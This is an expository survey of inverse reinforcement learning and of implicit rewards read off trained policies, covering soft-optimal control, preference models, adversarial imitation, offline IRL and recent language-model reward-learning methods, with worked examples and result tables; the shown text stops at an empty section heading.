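# Learning a reward function as a by-product of policy learning, compared with separate inverse reinforcement learning

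## Rewards, policies and the equation that links them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, which scores actions, from the behaviour of an expert assumed to be pursuing it. Reinforcement learning is the reverse: a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two uses for IRL, which were acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising.

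Someone who has recorded an expert can also skip learning a reward and train a policy to copy the recording. Under a common assumption about how the expert chooses, the trained policy already contains a reward, which anyone with the policy can compute from its probabilities without training a second network. Researchers call this an implicit reward, in contrast to an explicit reward model, which is a network trained to output a reward. They now use implicit rewards for robots and language models, but disagree about how well these can replace a separately learned reward.

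### States, actions and data

Both approaches describe behaviour as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from $s$ and $a$ alone, and the reward function gives a number $r(s,a)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. The agent aims for a large sum of these discounted rewards.

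*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to drive across a city as quickly as possible. Its state is the car's position and surroundings, its actions are turns and changes of speed, and its reward might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. A language model can be described in the same terms. In the formulation used in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token. Researchers typically leave out the discount here, so $\gamma = 1$. The reward is whatever makes one finished answer better than another, which people usually can't write down as a formula.

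The learner instead gets demonstrations, which are records of an expert at work, such as a skilled driver's trips or answers that people wrote to prompts. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes such a dataset as a list of triples $(s,a,s')$ and points out that it lacks rewards. The data are offline when the learner has only this fixed log and cannot try actions in the environment.

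Preference pairs are a different kind of evidence, in which a person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced the environment's reward with human choices between short segments of an agent's behaviour. Those segments generally began from different states, whereas two language model responses being compared normally answer the same prompt, which simplifies the algebra later on.

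The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits the policy that makes the expert's actions most likely. For language models this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Cloning is easy to run, but its errors compound. In driving, for example, a small mistake can take the car down a street the expert never used, where the policy has nothing to copy and is likely to make a worse mistake. Gammelli and colleagues contrast a cloned policy that has learned to turn right at one junction with an IRL learner that has learned to prefer fast roads. That preference still applies at junctions missing from the demonstrations.

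### The soft-optimal policy

An agent that simply maximised reward would take the best action every time. Its behaviour would reveal which action is best and nothing about how much worse the others are. Experts also vary more than that, and two trips by the same driver may differ. The usual repair is an agent that wants reward but pays for departing from a reference policy $\mu$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

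The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\mu)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. If $\mu$ is uniform, the penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of $\pi$. This is why this family of problems is called "entropy-regularised" or "soft".

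Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Take a single decision in which action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, and define

$$V=\beta\log\sum_a \mu(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^\star(a)=\mu(a)\,e^{(Q(a)-V)/\beta}.$$

$V$ is exactly the number that makes the probabilities $\pi^\star(a)$ add up to one. Solving the second formula for $Q(a)$ and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$ whatever,

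$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=V-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The last term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^\star$. So $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $V$ is the best attainable score.

With many steps the same argument applies at every state, provided that $Q$ takes the future into account. The result is three equations that hold together:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$$

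$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, minus the expected later penalties. The soft value $V(s)$ is the same expectation before the agent has picked an action. Substituting the second equation into the third gives the soft Bellman equation. For a uniform reference, finitely many actions and $\gamma<1$, Kang proves that applying this equation once to any two candidate Q-functions shrinks the gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Exactly one Q-function therefore solves the equation, and repeated applications converge to it. The proof fails at $\gamma=1$, the language-model case, but if responses have bounded length, one can compute the values backwards from the last token.

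Suppose the car reaches a junction with two exits worth $Q=1$ and $Q=0$, the reference policy chooses each with equal probability, and $\beta=1$. Then the soft value $V$ is about 0.62 and the car takes the better exit 73% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, $V$ rises to 0.93 and the car takes the better exit more than 99.9% of the time. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the soft value approaches the maximum $Q$ and the problem becomes ordinary optimal control, which *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) treats as a limiting case.

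The formula does not require an expert who likes randomness. Economists who study sequences of choices reached the same equations by assuming that the agent maximises exactly, but that each option carries a private random shock the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent, so they cannot be distinguished from a log of states and actions. The formula does require the shocks to follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel. A single $\beta$ does not fit a driver who makes more mistakes at confusing junctions than at clear ones, for reasons unrelated to what the exits are worth.

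### Reading the equation in both directions

Reinforcement learning starts from $r$, solves for $Q$ and $V$, and ends with $\pi$. The reverse reading starts from $\pi$. Taking logarithms of the policy equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

and writing out $Q$ turns this into a formula for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

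*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) builds a training method for robots on this inversion. The log-ratio can be computed directly from the policy, but the two terms in $V$ cannot, because many different rewards would have produced the same policy. Those two terms are an instance of potential-based shaping, which adds a function of the next state to the reward, subtracts the same function of the current state, and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Both terms can therefore be dropped, and the remaining log-ratio is itself a reward for which $\pi$ is optimal. If $r=\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ and $V=0$ everywhere, then $Q=r$, the sum inside the soft value becomes $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1$, and its logarithm is zero, which is consistent with $V=0$.

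At the junction, an observer who sees the car take the exits 73% and 27% of the time computes log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62. Their difference, 1, is the true gap between the exits, but the observer cannot recover the original levels, 1 and 0, from the log-ratios.

This algebra does not test whether the expert behaved as the model assumes. It yields some reward for any policy that gives no probability to actions the reference policy rules out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues accept that every language model is optimal for some reward over tokens, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anyone's aims. Whether the reward values carry useful information depends on how the policy was produced, and only experiments can settle it.

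### Preferences and the training objective for language models

Preference pairs need a further assumption, which connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first to

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

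where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. A lead of one unit means a 73% chance of being the preferred response and a lead of two means 88%, whether the rewards are near zero or near a hundred. When the reward attaches to single steps or tokens, the sum over each sequence takes the place of $r(x,y)$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how engineers turn this into an explicit reward model. They often take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Then they train the policy to maximise

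$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

with the SFT model as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty has practical work to do. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can drift away from such text, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

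This is the single-decision problem again, with the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. The best policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ corresponds to $V$. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate, so engineers use reinforcement learning to approach the best policy. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this to train a policy on preference pairs without a reward model.

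Treating a response as one action is compatible with treating it as a string of token choices. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. But Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that ordinary practice mixes the two treatments awkwardly, because the reward model scores only the finished response while the reinforcement learning algorithm estimates values token by token.

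### Which comes first

Engineers can order the reward and the policy in three ways. The usual language-model pipeline learns the reward first. Labellers compare responses sampled from the SFT model, and engineers train a reward model on those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy while the reward stays fixed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues criticise this pipeline because it requires training several large models and a great deal of sampling during training.

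IRL from demonstrations more often alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. In Gammelli and colleagues' general scheme, the algorithm updates the reward, then updates the policy to maximise it, and repeats until neither changes. Demonstrations contain no losing examples, so the current policy provides them. Each reward update looks for a reward on which the expert scores above the policy, and each policy update aims to close the gap. Watson and colleagues list the drawbacks of this approach, which include instability and sensitivity to settings. Starting from a cloned policy helps less than hoped, because the early rewards are inaccurate and training on them undoes the cloning. Learning from preferences also alternates when people keep labelling as the agent learns. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, includes a warning that the reward then changes while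 the policy is learning to maximise it.

The remaining order is to learn the policy first. Watson and colleagues clone the expert, compute the log-ratio between the cloned policy and a reference policy, and use it as a fixed reward to improve the policy with further experience. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to large behaviour models, which are big robot policies cloned from demonstrations. DPO also learns the policy first, but from preference pairs instead of demonstrations. A closely related method fits a soft Q-function to the demonstrations and computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. These methods need one fewer network and usually one fewer training loop, but any errors in the policy or Q-function carry over into the reward.

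### Why anyone wants the reward

One reason to learn a reward, even with a working policy in hand, is to retrain when circumstances change. Ng and Russell, in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the city closes a bridge, the old turns may lead nowhere, but a preference for fast roads can still guide a new policy. Gammelli and colleagues add the case of a learner whose body or dynamics differ from the expert's, so that the expert's best actions are not the best ones for the learner. The argument is strongest for a reward that describes the task itself. A log-ratio also contains shaping terms that depend on the old environment's values, and these may be harmful in a different environment.

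A reward can also be used to score behaviour that the policy did not produce, such as another driver's route or another model's answer. Engineers use these scores to pick the best of several sampled responses to a prompt, or to steer a search while the text is still being generated. Sometimes people want only the reward. Kang's examples include a labour economist who infers what workers value from the jobs they accept, and a health economist who wants to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit when they choose a treatment. People similarly hope that a trained machine's reward would show what it is pursuing.

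Picking the better of two answers to one prompt requires only the difference between their rewards, and the unknown $V$ cancels in that difference. $V$ does not cancel when the reward is used to compare answers to different prompts, retrain in a new environment or support a claim about goals.

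## Inferring a reward first and training a policy on it

A separate pipeline first trains a reward function, then trains a policy to maximise it. To learn the reward from demonstrations, most methods have to generate other behaviour to compare with the expert's, and generating it takes much of their computation.

### From inequalities to feature counts

In 2000, Ng and Russell considered a small decision process with known transitions and an expert whose complete policy is known. The expert's action in a state is optimal if no other action there leads to more expected reward. For every state and every alternative action, that condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Many rewards satisfy all the inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell chose the reward that maximizes the total margin in expected reward between the expert's actions and the next-best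 actions, minus a penalty on large rewards, which a linear program can find.

A real dataset contains a collection of trips rather than a complete policy. For that case, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether a road is fast or a junction has a stop sign. They chose weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far, computed the best policy for those weights, added that policy to the ones already found, and repeated the process.

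This scheme assumes a strictly optimal expert. *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008), which included an application to the GPS traces of taxi drivers, assumed a soft-optimal expert instead and looked for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, derive the resulting update in a more general setting. Set the temperature to 1 and pay the agent an entropy bonus, so that $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward. The discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions is then

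$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The second form follows because $Q_\theta$ includes the soft value of the next state, which cancels against the value subtracted one step later, leaving only the value of the starting state $s_0$. A reward therefore explains the expert well if the expert scores high on it relative to the best soft policy. Making every action more rewarding does not improve the fit, because it raises both terms.

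The gradient of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is simple. Since $\pi_\theta$ is already the best policy for $r_\theta$, a tiny change in the policy has no first-order effect on the value, and only the direct change in the rewards along its path counts. With a linear reward $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features, the result is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

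which is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's.

Suppose the expert's trips average 8 km of fast road and 3 stop signs, while the soft-optimal driver for the current weights averages 5 km and 6 stop signs. Ignoring the discount, the gradient is +3 for fast road and −3 for stop signs. The update raises the weight on fast road and lowers the weight on stop signs, and updates stop once the driver's averages match the expert's. Many policies could match those averages, and the method selects the one with the most entropy, hence the name.

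The second term creates the nested loop. The learner's 5 km and 6 stop signs describe the best soft policy for one setting of the weights, so updating the weights means solving the soft Bellman equation again to get new values. On a street map with known transitions, this is a modest computation. A robot with unknown dynamics may need a full reinforcement learning run, with new trials in the world, for every small change to the reward. Kang includes an earlier algorithm from economics in the lineage of these methods, Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm. It has the same nested structure, solving the agent's decision problem again at each step of a likelihood search.

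Most later algorithms save time by taking only one or a few policy steps between reward updates. The policy is then only roughly optimal for the current reward, so the gradient is approximate. Zeng, Li and colleagues prove that their version of this shortcut still converges if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt.

### Classifiers as rewards

Matching feature counts requires someone to choose the features. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published by Ho and Ermon in 2016, instead trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the current policy. The policy then trains on a reward such as $\log D(s,a)$, which is high where its behaviour resembles the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy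 until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

Write $d_E(s,a)$ and $d_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit a state and take an action there. Given equal amounts of data from both, the best possible classifier is

$$D^\star(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

When GAIL's policy matches the expert, $d_E=d_\pi$ and the classifier outputs one half everywhere. The reward is computed from the logarithm of that output, so it is the same for every action, and a new agent trained on it learns nothing about the task. Classifiers from earlier in training score some actions higher than others, but those scores reflect how the expert differed from a policy that training has since replaced.

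The junction from the first section illustrates the disappearance. The expert takes the better exit 73% of the time, and a new policy starts at 50%. If both reach the junction equally often, the classifier's log-odds, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, are $\log(0.73/0.50)=0.38$ for the better exit and $\log(0.27/0.50)=-0.62$ for the other. The observer computed the same log-ratios earlier from the policy alone. Once the learner also takes the better exit 73% of the time, both log-odds are zero.

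Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2017, keeps the information by putting the policy's own probability into the classifier's formula:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ is trained in the discriminator $D$, because the algorithm can compute $\pi(a\mid s)$ directly. Each round collects trajectories from the current policy and trains $f$ by standard classification to separate them from the demonstrations. A reinforcement learning step then updates the policy using the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. On average, the term $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is an entropy bonus, so the policy is trained on a soft control problem with $f$ as its reward.

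At convergence $D$ is again one half everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f}=\pi$, and since $\pi$ has matched the expert, $f=\log\pi_E$. At the junction $f$ settles at −0.31 for one exit and −1.31 for the other. These values differ by 1, the true gap between the exits, and the difference remains after the classifier can no longer tell the policy from the expert.

Given a good copy of the expert's policy, one could compute $\log\pi_E$ without adversarial training. To recover more than this, AIRL splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term, $f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. Under restrictive conditions on the dynamics and the reward, $g$ matches the expert's reward up to a constant. When those conditions fail, the separately trained network adds little to the information already in the policy's probabilities. Adversarial training may still have helped find that policy, because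 it corrects the learner on the states it reaches, which cloning never does.

### Learning from a fixed log

GAIL and AIRL need new trajectories from the current policy in every round of training. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, notes that this rules them out where the learner has only logged data and can't experiment, as with patients or cars on public roads.

Zeng, Li and colleagues avoid the restriction by simulating the environment. Their algorithm, Offline ML-IRL (ML for maximum likelihood), first fits a model to logged transitions, which need not come from the expert. In the experiments, the model is an ensemble of neural networks, each predicting a bell curve over the robot's next state. The inner loop then trains a policy inside the model. A learned model can be badly wrong about situations missing from the log, and a policy that maximises reward inside it will tend to exploit the errors.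 The inner loop therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, measuring uncertainty by the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. This discourages the policy from entering situations the log does not cover.

Each round updates the policy and the reward. The policy takes an improvement step inside the model, using the current reward minus the penalty. To update the reward, the algorithm draws one expert trajectory from the demonstrations and one learner trajectory from the model, then adjusts the reward parameters to raise the expert trajectory's total reward and lower the learner's. This is the maximum-entropy gradient, estimated from one trajectory of each kind, with a neural network in place of the linear reward.

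The expert's trajectories come from the real world and the learner's from the model, so the algorithm's objective differs from the true likelihood. Zeng, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the difference that depends only on the model's errors at the states and actions the expert visits. A log that covers only the expert's usual routes is therefore enough. If the reward is linear in its features and the log has that coverage, any stationary point the algorithm reaches has close to the best achievable likelihood. For a neural-network reward, they prove only that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best.

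They tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations, using three kinds of additional log from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. Offline ML-IRL had the highest average return in six of the nine combinations and fell behind on all three logs for the hopper, a one-legged robot. The returns with the log that covers expert behaviour best were:

| Method | Hopper | Halfcheetah | Walker2d |
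|---|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL | 3,347 | 11,231 | 4,201 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,801 | 4,472 | 2,329 |
| ValueDICE (imitation by matching distributions) | 3,073 | 1,125 | 3,191 |
| CLARE (another model-based offline IRL method) | 3,350 | 623 | 960 |
| Expert | 3,512 | 12,175 | 5,384 |

Part of Offline ML-IRL's lead comes from extra data. It learned from the additional transitions as well as the demonstrations, while behavioural cloning and ValueDICE trained on the demonstrations alone. Zeng, Li and colleagues chose this because it improved those baselines. Coverage also matters, as the theory predicts. On halfcheetah, the return falls from 11,231 to 7,641 when the log comes only from a mediocre policy. The published comparison leaves out IQ-Learn, the main method for computing a reward from a fitted Q-function, because its performance was unstable in these experiments, so the results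 don't show how the separate pipeline compares with that alternative.

Park's BiCQL-ML does without an environment model and an explicit policy, but it still alternates between two phases. One fits a soft Q-function to the current reward by conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the values of actions absent from the log. The other adjusts the reward network towards $Q(s,a)-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$, which is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. Park uses this regression because the likelihood of the expert's actions depends only on $Q$ and therefore gives the reward network no gradient when $Q$ is held fixed.

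If the first phase solved the soft Bellman equation exactly, the second would return the same reward that the first phase started with, but the conservative penalty changes the reward. For a logged action, the penalty equals $\alpha\big(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\big)$, which is $\alpha$ times the negative log-likelihood of that action under the soft policy. The expert's choices therefore affect the reward through a term that Park introduces to guard against overestimated values. Because the Q-function is trained on the whole log, a clumsy driver's logged actions also affect the reward. Park's convergence proof assumes that a full round of updates brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which is a strong condition when $\gamma$ is near 1.

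Park reports that, with a single expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did better than cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three of four simulated robots, with ValueDICE slightly ahead on the fourth. Park gives the results as learning curves, without a table of final numbers. The reward was learned offline, but Park then trained a new policy on it in the simulator, which gave that policy fresh experience that a cloned policy never gets.

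Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, cut the link between the reward and the learner's policy altogether. Their reward measures how much the expert's future contains the features of a given state and action. A network learns a vector $M$ satisfying

$$M(s_t,a_t)=\phi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

along the demonstrations, and the reward is the length of that vector. The equation has the same form as the one for a value function, so the network can train alongside an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm without an adversary. Azad and colleagues also add small random disturbances to the expert's states and actions and train the network to give these altered copies less reward the further they lie from the originals.

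SR-Reward keeps the expert's feature counts from the maximum-entropy gradient and drops the learner's. This makes it stable but removes the only check on whether the expert was pursuing a frequent feature. If a driver spent much of every trip waiting at red lights, the method would reward waiting. Azad and colleagues report results on D4RL and robot manipulation tasks that are competitive with cloning and with offline algorithms that have the true reward. They recommend the method mainly for offline use, because the disturbed copies cover only the area near the demonstrations, and an exploring agent could find unfamiliar actions whose reward the network overestimates.

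### Reward models from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual pipeline for language models, the comparison comes directly from preference data, in which a labeller has marked one response to each prompt as better and another as worse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests apologising and naming a new deadline, and the rejected one suggests saying that the student was busy and the professor has to deal with it.

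Training on such a pair under the Bradley–Terry model follows the gradient

$$\nabla\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\sigma(r_l-r_w)\,\big(\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l\big),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. The bracket has the same shape as the maximum-entropy gradient, with the rejected response in the learner's place. The factor in front is the probability that the current reward model gives to the wrong choice. If the model already scores the apology two units higher, the factor is 0.12 and the pair has little effect. If it scores the rude answer two units higher, the factor is 0.88.

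This gradient does not involve a policy, so this stage has no nested loop, and engineers can check the finished reward model on held-out comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. Labellers replace IRL's inner loop, and their time is expensive. If engineers later need new comparisons because the policy's text has changed, training again alternates between the reward model and the policy, with labellers comparing the new text.

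### Rewards from written demonstrations

With written demonstrations, the likelihood approach requires comparing each answer with everything else the model might have written. Zeng, Viano and colleagues call this a limitation of choice models, which assume that every option is known. The practical substitute is to sample the competing answers from the current policy.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to questions where a model benefits from reasoning at length before it answers. The demonstrations contain the expert's answers but not the reasoning that led to them, so the likelihood of an answer is an intractable sum over every line of reasoning that might end in it. The IRL gradient avoids that sum. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it is $1/\beta$ times the difference between the average reward gradient on expert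 answers and the average on the policy's answers, and both averages can be estimated by sampling.

Cai and colleagues first used a critic, a language model that reads one answer and decides whether it came from the expert or the policy. This design had the same problem as GAIL. As the policy improved, the critic's decisions approached random guesses, so the reward approached noise, and the researchers observed unstable training. Their final method, RARO, gives the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and the critic picks the better one or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert answer and a fixed reward for a tie. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and a separate fixed reward for a tie.

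The tie option gives the critic a better choice than guessing when it can't distinguish the two answers. In one setting that Cai and colleagues tested, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55, while a random pick gives 0.5 on average. A tie is therefore the better choice unless the critic has a more than 55% chance of picking correctly. As the answers become equally good, the policy gets a steady tie reward instead of random ones and zeros. The critic and the policy both train by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

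Cai and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that combines four integers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each poem with the expert's.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B (% correct) | DeepMath, 7B (% correct) | Poetry, 7B (% wins against the expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
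| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beats SFT by a large margin on all three tasks, and on Countdown it comes close to a method that can check every answer. Iterative DPO, which learns the policy first, used the same demonstrations by treating the expert's answer as preferred to the policy's own. On DeepMath it ended below the starting model. However, it sampled one response per question in each of three rounds, whereas RARO samples continuously, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a critic.

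RARO needs several components to keep training stable. On DeepMath with the smallest model, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for SFT. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without the tie option and to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers. It fell to 35.4%, slightly below SFT, without the store of past answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting mistakes the policy no longer makes.

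A critic can also succeed for the wrong reason, by recognising the expert's style. To prevent this, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) includes the policy's own reasoning among the positive examples whenever its final answer agrees with the expert's, and includes expert reasoning with inserted errors among the negative examples. The method uses AIRL's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, but $D$ is a plain token classifier whose formula does not include the policy's probability, so AIRL's argument about what remains at convergence does not apply.

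Fanconi and colleagues' method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three reward spacings for each. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school arithmetic, a reward computed only at the end of the text gave 85.8% correct and a reward on every token gave 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for SFT. In mathematics, agreement with the expert's final answer is close to a correctness check, so this method has more information than a critic given only the text.

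Both of these rewards are hard to examine because each is a large neural network. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to eight named features of a response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the response's length, and its mix of topics. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic classifier to these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the response is the expert's. Anyone can look up how much each feature contributes. During training, PARED regularly refits the classifier to the policy's recent responses.

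The demonstrations were 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1, half for adult readers and half for children. Another language model compared each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B with the original. SFT won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, and PARED training on top of SFT raised this to 85.8%. DPO on top of SFT reached 82.0%, with an uncertainty interval that overlaps PARED's. Training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave 73.8%, below SFT alone. In this case, learning how the expert weighs the features worked better than maximising only helpfulness and harmlessness.

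That result did not hold for Gemma 3-4B, where PARED after SFT won 61.8% and the plain average 75.9%. PARED also did worse than SFT (72.1%) when it started from the original Qwen model without SFT. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's signal weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations, and that a single judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

### Using the reward without its original policy

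The separate pipeline requires sampling, a second model and keeping the two models in balance during training. In return, it should produce a reward that works without the policy it trained with, so that it can score other behaviour or train another agent. A preference reward model does this by construction, at least on text similar to its training data. For rewards learned from demonstrations, the evidence comes from a few experiments in which researchers stopped updating the reward and used it elsewhere.

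Zeng, Li and colleagues learned a reward from one log, used it to label the transitions in a different log, and trained a new policy on those labels. The policy did about as well as one trained by running the whole IRL procedure on the second log. This supports reusing a reward with new data, but the robot and its physics were the same in both cases, so the experiment did not cover reuse in a changed environment. Fanconi and colleagues used their classifier to choose among 16 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The classifier often still helped on other tasks and with other models.

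RARO's critic is also useful after training. When it chose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. But the critic and the policy are the same network, prompted for different roles, so RARO's reward, unlike a reward model, is not separate from the policy. When Cai and colleagues trained two networks instead, accuracy was 39.4%, about one standard deviation lower. Separating them therefore seems workable here, though it takes more memory.

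The clearest failure comes from PARED. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, froze it, and trained the SFT model on it. The frozen reward tended to rise with length, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although GPT-5.1's demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier typically rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than GPT-5.1's. The win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the classifier was repeatedly refitted. A classifier fitted only against the initial policy can keep rewarding a feature that no longer distinguishes the policy's responses from the expert's.

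Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could find the cause in the coefficients. When they removed length from the features and repeated the comparison, the frozen reward produced a win rate of 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. Most of the apparent need to refit the reward had therefore come from the length feature.

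## Reading the reward off a value function fitted to demonstrations

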